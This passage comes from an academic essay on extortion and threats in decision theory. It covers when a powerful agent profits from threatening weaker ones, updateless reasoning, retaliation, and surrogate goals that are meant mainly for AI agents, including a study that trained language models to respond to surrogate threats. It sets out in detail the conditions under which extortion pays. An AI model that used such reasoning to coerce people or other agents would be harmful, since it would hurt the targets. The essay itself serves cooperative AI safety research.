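Some commenters thought prosecutors might not respond to such signals, because they follow a fixed routine of threatening everyone and punishing whoever refuses. Others replied that the routine exists because it works, so it might change if enough defendants refused. One suggested that the group pay the members who would lose least by refusing, instead of expecting everyone to refuse.

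In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, law professors Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar ask how a prosecutor with limited resources can credibly threaten so many people with trials. They argue that if defendants refused plea bargains together, many would face no charges or get off lightly. But defendants find it very hard to coordinate, and the prosecutor can divide them by choosing when to make offers and to whom.

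Alice could do something similar if she could press her button only once. Suppose she plans to ruin one refuser at random. If all twenty targets refuse, each expects to lose $500, which is less than the $1,000 she demands. If only five refuse, each expects to lose $2,000. Refusing is worthwhile only if more than ten people do it. But Alice can publish a list and announce that she will ruin the first person on it who refuses. If the targets believe her, the first person pays, because he would certainly be ruined if he refused. The second is then in the same position, and so on down the list. Everyone pays, so she collects $20,000 without pressing the button.

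Her advantage comes from being able to punish people separately. Baumann considers a button that would take $1,000 from each of ten people at once, and points out that each would be tempted to refuse and hope that the others paid enough to satisfy her. Anyone who paid might lose the money and still be punished because somebody else refused. Baumann suggests that Bob might even benefit from splitting himself into several agents, if he could, but isn't confident that this would work.

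### Threats to tell other people

Onlookers can also do the harm. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies people who extort money by threatening false reports. It cites an investigation of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and then wrote scathing reviews of anyone who complained.

In the model, a principal, such as an employer, deals with a long series of agents, one at a time. Each agent chooses how much effort to make, which burdens him and benefits her. She then decides how much to pay him. Later agents see neither his effort nor his pay, only a public message he sends afterwards. Since she will never meet him again, she pays him only because a bad report would make later agents stop working for her.

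This can work well if agents don't misuse their reports. If the principal cares enough about the future, all the agents work at the efficient level and she pays them for it.

Barron and Guo then let each agent make a threat when he chooses how hard to work. The principal sees the threat but later agents don't, and the agent always follows through. Suppose the work would cost him $60 and she would pay him $60 for it. He can instead do no work and threaten to report her unless she pays him $59. She was willing to pay $60 to avoid a bad report, so she pays, and he is $59 better off than if he had worked. Every agent faces the same temptation, so nobody works. The principal then has no future cooperation to lose, so bad reports no longer worry her and she stops paying. The only equilibrium has no work and no pay, so the agents gain nothing from being able to extort her.

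The trouble is that an agent's leverage doesn't depend on his work. Barron and Guo define leverage as

L = δ/(1 − δ) × (Π̄ − Π̲),

where Π̄ and Π̲ are the principal's highest and lowest future payoffs that his message can bring about, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the future. He can extort any payment below L whether or not he has worked. In the example with honest reports, more leverage allows more cooperation, but here it only makes extortion more profitable. To restore cooperation, an agent who works has to have more leverage than one who doesn't.

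Investigating the agents' work can reduce extortion if later agents punish the principal only when the investigation suggests that the complaining agent did his job. According to Barron and Guo's 2019 draft, perfect investigations would eliminate extortion. Imperfect ones leave an idle agent some leverage, so the principal has to pay the others more than enough to compensate them for their work. Investigating whether the principal paid usually doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the agent deserved the money.

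A continuing relationship between the principal and each agent can also help motivate the agents to work. Suppose both sides get v_H from the relationship if it goes well and v_L if it goes badly. If it goes badly when the principal refuses to pay an agent who worked, that agent's leverage rises by v_H − v_L. If it goes well only when she refuses to pay an agent who didn't work, that agent's leverage falls by the same amount. Working can therefore earn an agent up to 2(v_H − v_L) more in pay. An idle agent can also lose v_H − v_L directly if his idleness damages the relationship. The agents will therefore do work that costs them up to 3(v_H − v_L), which is little when v_H and v_L are close.

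Barron and Guo mention a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, where workers in the 1980s used the threat of grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use. Productivity was low and the plant eventually closed.

These agents can make credible threats more easily than Alice can, because they lose nothing by sending a bad report. But Barron and Guo still have to assume that the agents follow through, and they note that agents with a strict preference for telling the truth wouldn't extort anyone. They also consider a version in which some agents lose more than others by committing to a threat. Some agents then extort the principal while others work. The principal does best with weaker punishments, which make extortion less tempting but also lead the honest agents to work less.

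### Several threateners bidding for one target

Baumann also considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same person and try to outbid one another with larger threats. This could be especially harmful because the target may be unable to pay them all, and some may then carry out their threats.

He tentatively thinks such auctions wouldn't work very well, because each extra demand makes giving in more expensive. Suppose several people have buttons like Alice's, any one of which would destroy all of Bob's $10,000, and each demands $1,000. Bob has to pay all of them to be safe. With two, he would pay $2,000 to keep $8,000. With five, he would pay $5,000 to keep $5,000, which raises Baumann's ratio r₂ to 1, the point at which he expects extortion to stop working well. With ten, paying would leave Bob with nothing, the same as if he had refused. If Bob expects even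 one of them to press regardless, he gains nothing by paying the others. Having more potential threateners also gives him more reason to adopt a policy of never giving in, since it may deter all of them.

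## Does the argument hold for an agent sure it will never be threatened?

Alice's reason to spare Bob was that someone who thinks as she does might threaten her, so Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes an exception for agents with role confidence. In the earlier example, where one target in ten refuses and the correlation is 0.6, threatening Bob gained Alice $850 on average but added $1,140 to her expected loss if someone who could threaten her was certain to exist. If the chance that such a person exists is only q, the added loss is $1,140 times q, so threatening Bob is profitable on average when q is below 850/1,140, or about 0.75.

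So Alice only needs to be slightly more than 25% confident that nobody can threaten her. She needs more confidence if targets refuse more often.

| Share of targets who refuse | Value of q below which threatening pays | How sure of her safety Alice must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.42 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.08 | 92% |

In Treutlein's model of cooperation between distant agents, an agent likewise can't expect any benefit from a type of agent that it is certain doesn't exist. Partial doubt can also matter more in his model than it does for Alice. In one example, two types of agent can each invest in the other's goals, with returns that grow as the square root of the investment. If each type assigns half as much probability to the other's existence, the gains from trade fall to roughly a quarter. Alice's choice is all or nothing, so her expected loss falls only in proportion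 to q.

Alice's confidence also affects what she can infer from her choice. Oesterheld points out that an agent who acts for a particular reason learns nothing about people who don't have that reason. If Alice threatens Bob only because she feels safe, she learns only about others who feel safe. But if she is wrong about her safety, whoever can threaten her is stronger and probably feels just as safe, so her choice may be excellent evidence about theirs. If the correlation is perfect in that case, she has to be about 55% sure of her safety, rather than 25%, before threatening Bob benefits her.

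### When everyone knows their place

In Oesterheld's donation ladder, players who didn't know their positions had reason to give $5 to the person below instead of keeping $2. He also considers a version in which they do know. Player 1 has nobody above her, so her giving can't be evidence that she will receive anything, and she keeps her $2. Player 2 foresees this, so nothing he does is evidence that she gives, and he keeps his money too. The same reasoning applies to Player 3 and everyone below, so nobody gives.

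Suppose Carol can threaten Alice, Alice can threaten Bob, and all three know that nobody can threaten Carol. Correlation gives Carol no reason to hold back, so she threatens Alice. Alice knows that Carol will do this whether or not Alice threatens Bob, so sparing Bob wouldn't be evidence that Carol would spare her. A known hierarchy therefore removes the reason for restraint even from people who are certain that someone will threaten them.

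Oesterheld thinks players far down the ladder might avoid reasoning about everyone above them. Player 42 keeps her money only because she has thought about what the 41 players above her will do. Player 1 can hardly fail to notice that nobody is above her, and Player 2 may not be able to ignore it either. But players in double-digit positions might manage not to think that far, and return to the simpler thought that the player just above is in nearly the same situation and will probably make the same choice.

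Suppose Player 42 believes that the players near the top keep their money and everyone below some point gives. She thinks the first giver is equally likely to be anyone from Player 2 to Player 100. If she gives, the first giver must be one of the 41 players from 2 to 42, and in 40 of those 41 cases Player 41 gives as well. If she keeps her money, so does Player 41. Giving therefore raises her chance of receiving $5 by about 98 percentage points, and an increase of 40 points would be enough to justify it.

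But if she followed the argument to its end, she would no longer be uncertain about the first giver, because the argument implies that there isn't one. A player who has understood the argument can't easily forget it. She could decide to ignore it, but a player who can hold herself to such a decision is already partly updateless. More capable reasoners may also find it harder to stay ignorant. Real hierarchies, moreover, are often too short to have a Player 42. For example, a town with one gang, a few smaller criminals and many shopkeepers has only three levels.

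### Hidden and open power

In Oesterheld's story about civilizations that mostly hide from each other, the strongest civilization also holds back because it doesn't know it is the strongest. Oesterheld suggests that the civilizations might hide partly to preserve this ignorance. If they all revealed their power, the strongest would learn that it had nothing to fear. It would then have no reason to be friendly, unless it had already committed to being friendly or was updateless. The second strongest would know this, and restraint could unravel as it does on the ladder.

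A civilization learns its rank from the others' displays of strength, so hiding its own strength keeps it ignorant of its rank only if the others hide too. If they reason alike, its decision to hide makes it more likely that they will. But a civilization may also be tempted to show its strength to scare off attackers, and once the strongest ones do that, silence starts to look like weakness.

Experience can also reduce this ignorance. Suppose there are 100 civilizations that meet at random, and each will eventually be able to threaten any weaker one. A civilization that has met one other, and found it weaker, has a 2% chance of being the strongest of all. If it has met 25 and all were weaker, the chance is 26%. With Alice's payoffs and the same correlation of 0.6, a 26% chance is just high enough to make threats worthwhile.

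### Choosing before knowing one's role

Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might refrain from making threats even if it knows it will never be threatened. It would reason that in the original position, before it knew its role, it was equally likely to be the threatener or the target.

With the same figures, a policy of threatening gains Alice $850 if she turns out to be the threatener. If she turns out to be the target, it costs her $1,140, because others who reason as she does are more likely to threaten her. Each role has a 50% chance, so the policy gains her $425 and costs her $570 on average. An updateless Alice therefore refrains, and she still refrains after learning that she is strong. As before, this depends on some targets refusing.

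Baumann compares this reasoning to counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks a person for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The problem is whether she should pay once the coin has landed tails, given that she will never meet Omega again.

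A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss. An updateless agent still pays after the toss, when paying just costs her $100. The $850 that a strong Alice could make from Bob is like that $100, since she gives it up for the sake of a role that she now knows isn't hers.

The case for paying Omega is much less sensitive to the odds, though. Paying is the better policy unless the chance of tails exceeds 99%. With Alice's figures, restraint stops being the better policy once her original chance of being the threatener exceeds 57%. Omega's predictions are also assumed to be perfect, whereas the 0.6 in Alice's case is only an illustration.

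### Why keep to the policy?

Several commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* defend paying. One argues that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when the coin lands tails, you have to pay when it does. Another, who worked on AI systems that remain stable when they modify themselves, argues that any agent that wouldn't pay would change itself into one that would. Oesterheld makes a similar case for updatelessness. An agent that could commit itself before learning new facts would do so, and it could become updateless instead of making a separate commitment for every possible situation. He mentions other justifications but considers them less well established.

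These arguments are convincing for an agent that doesn't yet know its role. But Alice already knows that she is strong. If she binds herself now, she gives up $850 and gets nothing for it.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, thinks this difference matters. He defends evidential agents that act on everything they have learned. Such an agent should commit itself in advance if it can, but otherwise DiGiovanni sees no reason for it to act as though it were still ignorant, since the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He compares this to the view that someone "born into" counterfactual mugging shouldn't pay. However, he accepts that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be best from the earlier point of view.

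Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, formulates a principle that helps explain the disagreement. Under this principle, a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out. The principle can fail even for an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way and knows that it will choose rationally. For example, "never make threats" can be the best plan for Alice before she knows she is strong, but a bad one to carry out once she knows. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by judging both the plan and the act from the earlier point of view. DiGiovanni would instead let the two judgments differ when Alice has made no commitment.

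Agents that update do worse in another version of the problem, described in a comment on Nesov's post. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases gains $9,900 however the coin lands. Someone who considers only the world she is in sees no benefit in paying, so she refuses and gets nothing.

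This shows that ignoring how things might have gone can leave an agent worse off in every case, but not that a strong Alice is making a mistake, because she comes out ahead by threatening Bob. Only the Alice who turned out to be weak would have done better with the other policy.

Perhaps the strong Alice still cares about that other Alice. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that people stop caring about a possible world once they observe that things went differently. If Alice still cares, she has a reason to refrain even when she takes into account everything she knows. But this reason depends on her values, which another strong agent may not share.

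Causal decision theory may also be able to produce updateless behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider agents that can't tell whether they are real or simulated by someone trying to predict them. A simulated agent's actions can cause the predictor to treat the real agent better. Cooper et al. prove that under certain conditions, suitable beliefs about being simulated can lead a causal agent to the policy that looked best in advance. Similarly, Alice might worry that someone stronger is simulating her to find out how she treats weaker people. That would give her a reason to spare Bob, but only by making her less confident that nobody can threaten her.

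### Which starting point counts?

Even an updateless agent has to judge its policies from some prior, the beliefs it starts with. One commenter on Nesov's post makes an exception for an agent built for a world where the coin lands tails. Its prior doesn't include heads, so it doesn't need to pay. By the same reasoning, an agent that was certain from the beginning that it would be the strongest has no weaker role to take into account.

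For causal agents, the starting point may have to be very early. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that relies on someone's DNA at birth. No commitment the person makes after birth can influence the prediction, so a causal agent sees no benefit in making one, even long before the decision.

Oesterheld gives an example with a clear starting point. Two people will each control a share of what a cake machine produces, but they won't know until tomorrow whether it makes strawberry or vanilla. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each can send one portion to himself or 1.2 portions to the other. Suppose both flavours are equally likely, and a portion of the less preferred flavour is worth 1 to each of them. If they both keep their own cake, each expects 1.5. If they agree that all the cake goes to whoever likes it more, each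 expects 2.2. Today they both have reason to make that agreement binding, even though the strawberry lover will get nothing and want to cancel it if the machine turns out to make vanilla.

Powerful agents may never have been unsure whether they would be threatened. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Lukas Gloor is sceptical of updateless compromises between distant agents because there seems to be no true original position. Even people who haven't thought about it much will have a rough idea of whether a compromise favours them. If someone becomes updateless because she expects to gain from it, she can't infer that people who expect to lose will do the same.

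The agents who expect to gain from general restraint in making threats are mostly those who expect to be weak, so their commitments may be poor evidence about what the strong will do. Gloor still thinks it could be reasonable for someone to act as if they had committed earlier, if they conclude on reflection that committing would have been rational.

Oesterheld is more optimistic about distant cooperation because nobody knows much about the universe as a whole. An agent that is disadvantaged here may do better elsewhere, and an agent that dominates its own surroundings can't be sure that agents with its values dominate everywhere. That uncertainty gives the dominant agent a reason for restraint, but only if it cares about what happens elsewhere.

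The starting point must also include situations in which the policy does badly. One commenter imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to meet either being does better with a policy of refusing. The usual answer is that once Omega has appeared, it is much more likely to be real than No-mega. With threats, the opposite case is less far-fetched, because some agents might prefer to exploit people who are known never to make threats.

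### Are equal odds reasonable?

Baumann assumes equal odds without arguing for them, but the assumption doesn't require everyone to be equally powerful. Suppose one strong agent can threaten twenty weak ones, and Alice is equally likely to be any of the 21. She has only a 1/21 chance of being strong, but if she is, she would make twenty threats. On average, a policy of threatening gains her about $810 (20 × $850/21) and costs her about $1,086 (20 × $1,140/21). The ratio of gain to cost is the same as before, because each threat has one threatener and one target.

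But this works only if Alice could have been any of them. A government planning its foreign policy has always known roughly how large its country is. If an agent's prior gives it a 70% chance of being the threatener in any encounter, a policy of threatening is worth $595 and costs $342, so the agent makes threats even if it is updateless.

Different priors can also lead updateless agents to different policies. If agents who expected to be weak refrain from making threats while those who expected to be strong make them, the decisions of the weak are poor evidence of what the strong will decide. The correlation may then be much lower than 0.6, which further weakens the case for restraint. Agents could go back to a prior under which none of them has any idea which agent it will be, but it is unclear why a strong agent should use that prior instead of the one it actually had.

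### What would settle the question

Part of this disagreement is about whether Alice should judge her choice by what she knows now or by what she knew at some earlier point. Two people could agree on every probability and payoff and still disagree about this, so no experiment could settle it.

In a particular case, we might be able to find out whether a strong agent was ever ignorant of its role, and whether it could bind itself at the time. DiGiovanni and the defenders of updatelessness can agree that the agent should refrain from making threats if it did bind itself, but they disagree if it never had the chance. It would also help to know how likely the agent thought it was to be the strong one while it was ignorant, and how closely its choices matched those of agents who might have been stronger than it.

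Kundu and colleagues' games with language models could be adapted to test how agents behave on a ladder of threats when some know their positions and others don't. If models that knew they were at the top refrained as often as models that didn't know their positions, they would be acting as updateless agents do, though their reasoning might show that they just disliked making threats. If only models in the first few positions made threats, that would support Oesterheld's idea that players further down can avoid the unravelling.

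## What changes when the harm may reach others besides the target?

Alice's button may hurt people besides Bob. If it wipes out his bank, Carol may lose her savings too, which would give Carol a reason to retaliate. The risk of retaliation gives Alice an ordinary causal reason for restraint, which counts under any decision theory, even if she is certain that nobody will ever threaten her.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects extortionists to look for the most vulnerable target. He considers it pivotal how far a threat harms only that target, and he focuses on how much the target's values overlap with those of powerful agents. If the only other people an extortionist hurts are too weak to respond, the added harm makes the threat more destructive but no riskier for the extortionist.

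Suppose Bob loves a certain wood, and Alice threatens to burn it down. If Carol is powerful and loves the wood too, she may punish Alice. If Alice likes walking there herself, she would lose something too. But a popular wood is more profitable to threaten. If ten people would each pay $1,000 to save it, Alice can demand $10,000 instead of $1,000, and the fire is no harder to start. Baumann is unsure whether people make their values safer by persuading others to share them, because they gain allies who might retaliate but also give extortionists more reason to target those values.

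People with unusual values can't expect many others to mind when someone attacks what they care about. They may still benefit if others disapprove of extortion in general, but that disapproval may not cover retaliatory threats. People who love the wood, by contrast, will object to the fire whatever Alice's reason for starting it.

### How retaliation enters the payoffs

To account for a counterthreat, Baumann assumes that retaliation is certain and adds its cost to what the threat costs each side. In the earlier example, Bob has his own button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, which raises her cost to $2,500 and his loss to $11,000. This reduces r₁ to 0.4 and t, the ratio of damage to cost, from 20 to 4.4.

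Now suppose Carol retaliates instead and destroys the same $2,000. Alice's cost is still $2,500, so r₁ is still 0.4, but Bob's loss stays at $10,000 because Carol pays for the retaliation. This is better for Bob than making the counterthreat himself, which would make refusing more expensive for him and give him slightly more reason to pay Alice.

Carol has the same credibility problem as Alice, though, because hurting Alice won't bring back Carol's savings. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, and suspects that the prospect of retaliation, including prosecution, is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. However, someone preparing a counterthreat can look just like someone preparing a threat, and carrying out counterthreats may escalate the conflict.

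### How confident Alice has to be

As an illustration, suppose that Alice faces $20,000 of retaliation if the harm spreads beyond Bob, and that she can go into debt. Let s be her confidence that it will stay on him. Pressing the button then costs her $500 + (1 − s) × $20,000 on average. If one target in ten refuses and she always presses after a refusal, each threat earns her an average of

$900 − 0.1 × [$500 + (1 − s) × $20,000] = $850 − (1 − s) × $2,000.

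This is positive when s is above 0.575, so she needs to be about 58% confident.

That doesn't make the threat credible, because pressing still costs her at least $500 after a refusal. Suppose pressing also earns her $3,000 in reputation with onlookers. It is then worthwhile if (1 − s) × $20,000 is less than $2,500, which requires a confidence s above 87.5%. The extra $3,000 also makes it more profitable to threaten people in the first place.

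| Share of targets who refuse | Confidence needed for profit, without the $3,000 | Confidence needed for profit, with the $3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 58% | 43% |
| 20% | 83% | 68% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% |

With the $3,000 included, the threat always becomes profitable at a lower confidence than the 88% it needs to be credible. If Alice would gain by pressing after a refusal, then she gains whether or not the target pays, so the threat must be profitable. But a threat can be profitable without being credible. At 60% confidence and a 10% refusal rate, for example, Alice would like to be bound to press, but if she isn't, she will drop the matter when Bob refuses.

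Bob probably doesn't know how confident Alice is. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows what she would gain or lose by carrying out her threat, including effects on her reputation and the reactions of third parties. She carries it out only if she would gain. The target pays if the chance of this, multiplied by the harm to him, exceeds the demand. Bob should therefore pay Alice if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she is over 88% confident. The risk of spillover protects him only if he can be fairly sure that she takes it seriously.

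Alice may also be overconfident that the harm will stay on Bob. If she puts the chance at 95% but it is really 50%, she will press after a refusal and lose $7,500 on average, and her mistake will be bad for Bob and Carol too.

### Threatening a group

In Baumann's earlier example, a button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. If the ten don't support each other, he thinks they are probably worse off than Bob, because Alice can threaten them separately with impunity. He suggests ransomware may be an example of this. If they coordinate perfectly, threatening any one of them is less attractive than threatening Bob, because each has less to hand over but Alice risks just as much retaliation from the others.

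Suppose Alice instead threatens all ten at once and demands $100 from each, so the total is still $1,000. She has to decide how many payments will satisfy her. If nine are enough, anyone who expects the others to pay can keep his $100. She can prevent this by insisting on all ten, but then she has to carry out the threat if even one person refuses.

If each person independently pays 90% of the time, all ten pay only 35% of the time. Alice would have to press the other 65% of the time, compared with 10% when she threatened Bob alone. If she keeps what she collects, she makes about $574 on average instead of $850. Whenever she presses, everyone who paid loses $1,000 on top of the $100. Much like Carol, they then have every reason to retaliate and less reason to pay next time.

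Paying is worthwhile for each person only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nine others will pay. If they decide independently, each of the others has to be at least 77% likely to pay. Correlated decisions would help Alice. If the ten reason so alike that they all pay or all refuse, and they pay 90% of the time, she has to press only 10% of the time, as with Bob.

### Redirecting the harm

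Another approach is to accept that some threats will fail and try to make the failures less harmful. An agent can do this by adopting a surrogate goal, which is something it starts to care about so that extortionists will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the idea a year later.

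Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who fears death threats and comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. If the target refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody dies. Few people could change their values like this, so the proposal is mainly meant for AI systems.

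Suppose Bob lets an AI agent handle Alice's threats and designs it to treat a threat to burn $499 of her own money exactly as it would treat a threat to press the $500 button. Alice threatens to burn the money because that is slightly cheaper for her. If the agent refuses one time in ten, Bob pays as often as before, but his average loss per threat falls from $1,900 to $900 because Alice burns her money after a refusal instead of pressing the button. Alice still gains about $850 per threat on average.

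Suppose Alice is only 40% confident that the harm from her button would stay on Bob, and pressing it earns her no reputation. If the harm reached Carol, her retaliation could cost Alice $20,000. Threatening to press would therefore lose Alice $350 on average, so she leaves Bob alone. But burning her own money doesn't hurt Carol, so Alice has no retaliation to fear. If Bob's agent takes a threat to burn $499 seriously, Alice can make $850 by threatening Bob, who loses $900. His agent has then given up the protection Bob got from Carol's possible retaliation. To keep it, the agent should take a threat to burn money seriously only if Alice would burn about $12,500, which is what pressing the button would cost her on average.

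Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. The platinum sphere might fail this test because death threats are illegal. A surrogate goal that makes threats less attractive is also risky, since an extortionist might punish the target for adopting it by attacking the original goal.

Baumann also considers the problem of families, where a threat to kill one person puts pressure on all her relatives at once. If they each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of these goals puts pressure on only one person, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. If they all adopt the same goal, some of them may have to respond to threats that would otherwise have mattered mainly to others. Baumann proposes that people with similar original goals choose similar surrogate goals, and that people with different original goals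 choose different ones. He doesn't know how they would coordinate on this, and some might do better by choosing a goal other than the one assigned to them.

### The price of a surrogate goal

Bob can't make his surrogate goal perfectly neutral if he doesn't know what each kind of threat would cost Alice. In Baumann's private-information model, she threatens whichever goal is cheaper for her to harm. Bob can make her more likely to choose the surrogate by making it cheaper to harm on average, but this also improves her bargaining position. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, under which a threatener with a fully credible threat gets half the difference between the harm to the target and her own cost, so each dollar Bob takes off Alice's cost adds 50 cents to what he pays.

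Baumann's example has normally distributed costs. To put it in dollars, suppose each cost has a standard deviation of $1,000, Alice carries out her threat 10% of the time, and a threat against the original goal would cost Bob $10,000.

| How much cheaper the surrogate is for Alice on average | Chance that she targets it | Harm Bob avoids on average | Extra he pays on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
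| $0 | 50% | $500 | $282 |
| $1,000 | 76% | $760 | $600 |
| $2,000 | 92% | $921 | $1,025 |
| $3,000 | 98% | $983 | $1,504 |

With these numbers, Bob does best with a surrogate that deflects only just over half of all threats. If the original threat would instead cost him $100,000, he avoids ten times as much harm, so even the most generous surrogate in the table is worth its price. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats that would do enormous damage.

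Uncertainty can further increase how vulnerable a surrogate goal must be before a threatener will target it. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a threatener who does very badly if a target turns out to be hard to threaten and gains little if it is unusually easy. She therefore prefers a familiar goal to an unfamiliar one that is equally vulnerable on average. In Baumann's model, if the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly and the logarithm of the surrogate's vulnerability has a standard deviation of 1, she will target the surrogate only if it is at least about 2.7 times as vulnerable on average. Vulnerability here includes how strongly third parties would punish her. Baumann isn't sure that real cases involve such steep trade-offs.

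Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the surrogate goal. People usually infer what others value from what they do. But Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening it. An agent that does nothing to prevent platinum spheres gives observers little reason to think it cares about them. It could waste some resources on the goal to convince them, or its designers could make its goals visible.

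Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats in the right way. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked poorly. Training a model further on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three steps:

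1. The model checks whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

The last step hides the original because a model might give in less often if it knew that refusing would do no real harm. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the further training.

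These were older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the experiments tested only how targets respond, not whether threateners would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues also acknowledge the problem that Carol raises for Bob. An ordinary threat may involve a third party whom a simple surrogate threat does not affect, which makes it harder to say how an agent should respond.

### Improvements both sides can accept

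A surrogate goal can be a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves all parties at least as well off however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced such improvements for people who have representatives play a game for them. The people agree to restrict what their representatives can do, and to have them value outcomes differently than the people themselves do. This agreement is credible only if each side knows a lot about how the other's representative makes decisions.

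Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for commitments that outsiders can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. The countries agree to write down their choices in secret, reveal them simultaneously, and then carry out the outcome they have assigned to that combination of choices.

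| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

If both write "navy", for example, they toss a coin to decide whether to fight or share control of the seaway, which gives them −4 each on average. (The paper has −5.5, which seems to be a slip, since it doesn't fit the paper's formula.) Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same reasons as before for choosing one option over another. If they therefore choose as they would have without the agreement, neither can end up worse off on average, and they go to war half as often.

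However, "all parties" means only the players. An agreement that halves the risk of war probably also helps people who live near the seaway, but the definition doesn't require it to. Two gangs that agree to share a town instead of fighting over it could also be making a safe Pareto improvement, even if the town's residents end up worse off.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later proposed a scheme that deliberately involves an outsider. In their version of Chicken, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if neither swerves and 6 otherwise. The players agree never to crash in reality and to play the game on paper instead. If neither swerves on paper, they take losses as large as those from a crash and give the 24 they saved to an outsider, who bought the right to it in advance. If each drives straight one time in six, this happens once in 36 games, so the right is worth 2/3. The players split the price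 and have the same incentives as before. But the outsider now profits when neither swerves, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider can't influence the players.

Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. When players could pay each other, improvements were more common and larger, but agreeing on one tended to be harder.

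*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that bargain through programs that can read each other. If the agents' demands clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose an outcome in both sets. In the paper's example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each side prefers a different time, which is worth 3 to that side and 1 to the other, and a third time is worth 1 to both. If both insist on their preferred time, there is no meeting and they get nothing. Each can safely offer to fall back on the third time, because it gives the other side no more than giving in would have.

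DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent has reason to offer fallbacks of this kind. If they all do, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one agent without hurting another.

How much this helps Bob depends on what he can pay. If he can only pay $1,000 or nothing, the worst efficient outcome leaves him with $9,000, so a failed threat costs him no more than giving in. But if he can pay any amount up to $10,000, the worst efficient outcome leaves him with nothing, so the guarantee doesn't protect him from the button.

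### Will milder conflicts lead to higher demands?

The proof assumes that offering a fallback won't lead other agents to bargain harder against a program. But an agent that expects a milder conflict may be more willing to risk one.

Making conflict less destructive could leave both sides worse off. In the earlier example, two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource, and they fought in 4% of cases when conflict destroyed everything. Suppose conflict instead leaves each with 30% of the resource. Both would be better off if they behaved as before, but locking in is now worthwhile whenever the chance that the other has done so is below 50%. In the new equilibrium, each therefore locks in half the time. They fight in 25% of cases, and each gets 45% of the resource on average, down from 48%.

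The seaway agreement avoids this within the game by changing all the payoffs in proportion. But the countries may build larger navies beforehand because they expect the agreement to limit the damage, and the agreement can't prevent that.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two requirements that might keep agreements from raising demands. The first is that an agent must demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part in the agreement. The second is that it must demand what it would have if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. For example, an agent might demand 60% from everyone, but only because it expects most of them to take part. If it would otherwise have demanded 50%, it meets only the first requirement. The Center hasn't settled which requirement agents would insist on.

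The answer may affect when Bob should give his agent a surrogate goal. If he decides how often it will refuse before he adds the goal, he will know that refusals won't hurt him, so he may have it refuse more often. That would give Alice a reason to go back to threatening him with the button. If he adds the goal first and lets the agent decide, it will be as careful about refusing as if his own money were at stake.

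## How strongly are the decisions of different agents correlated?

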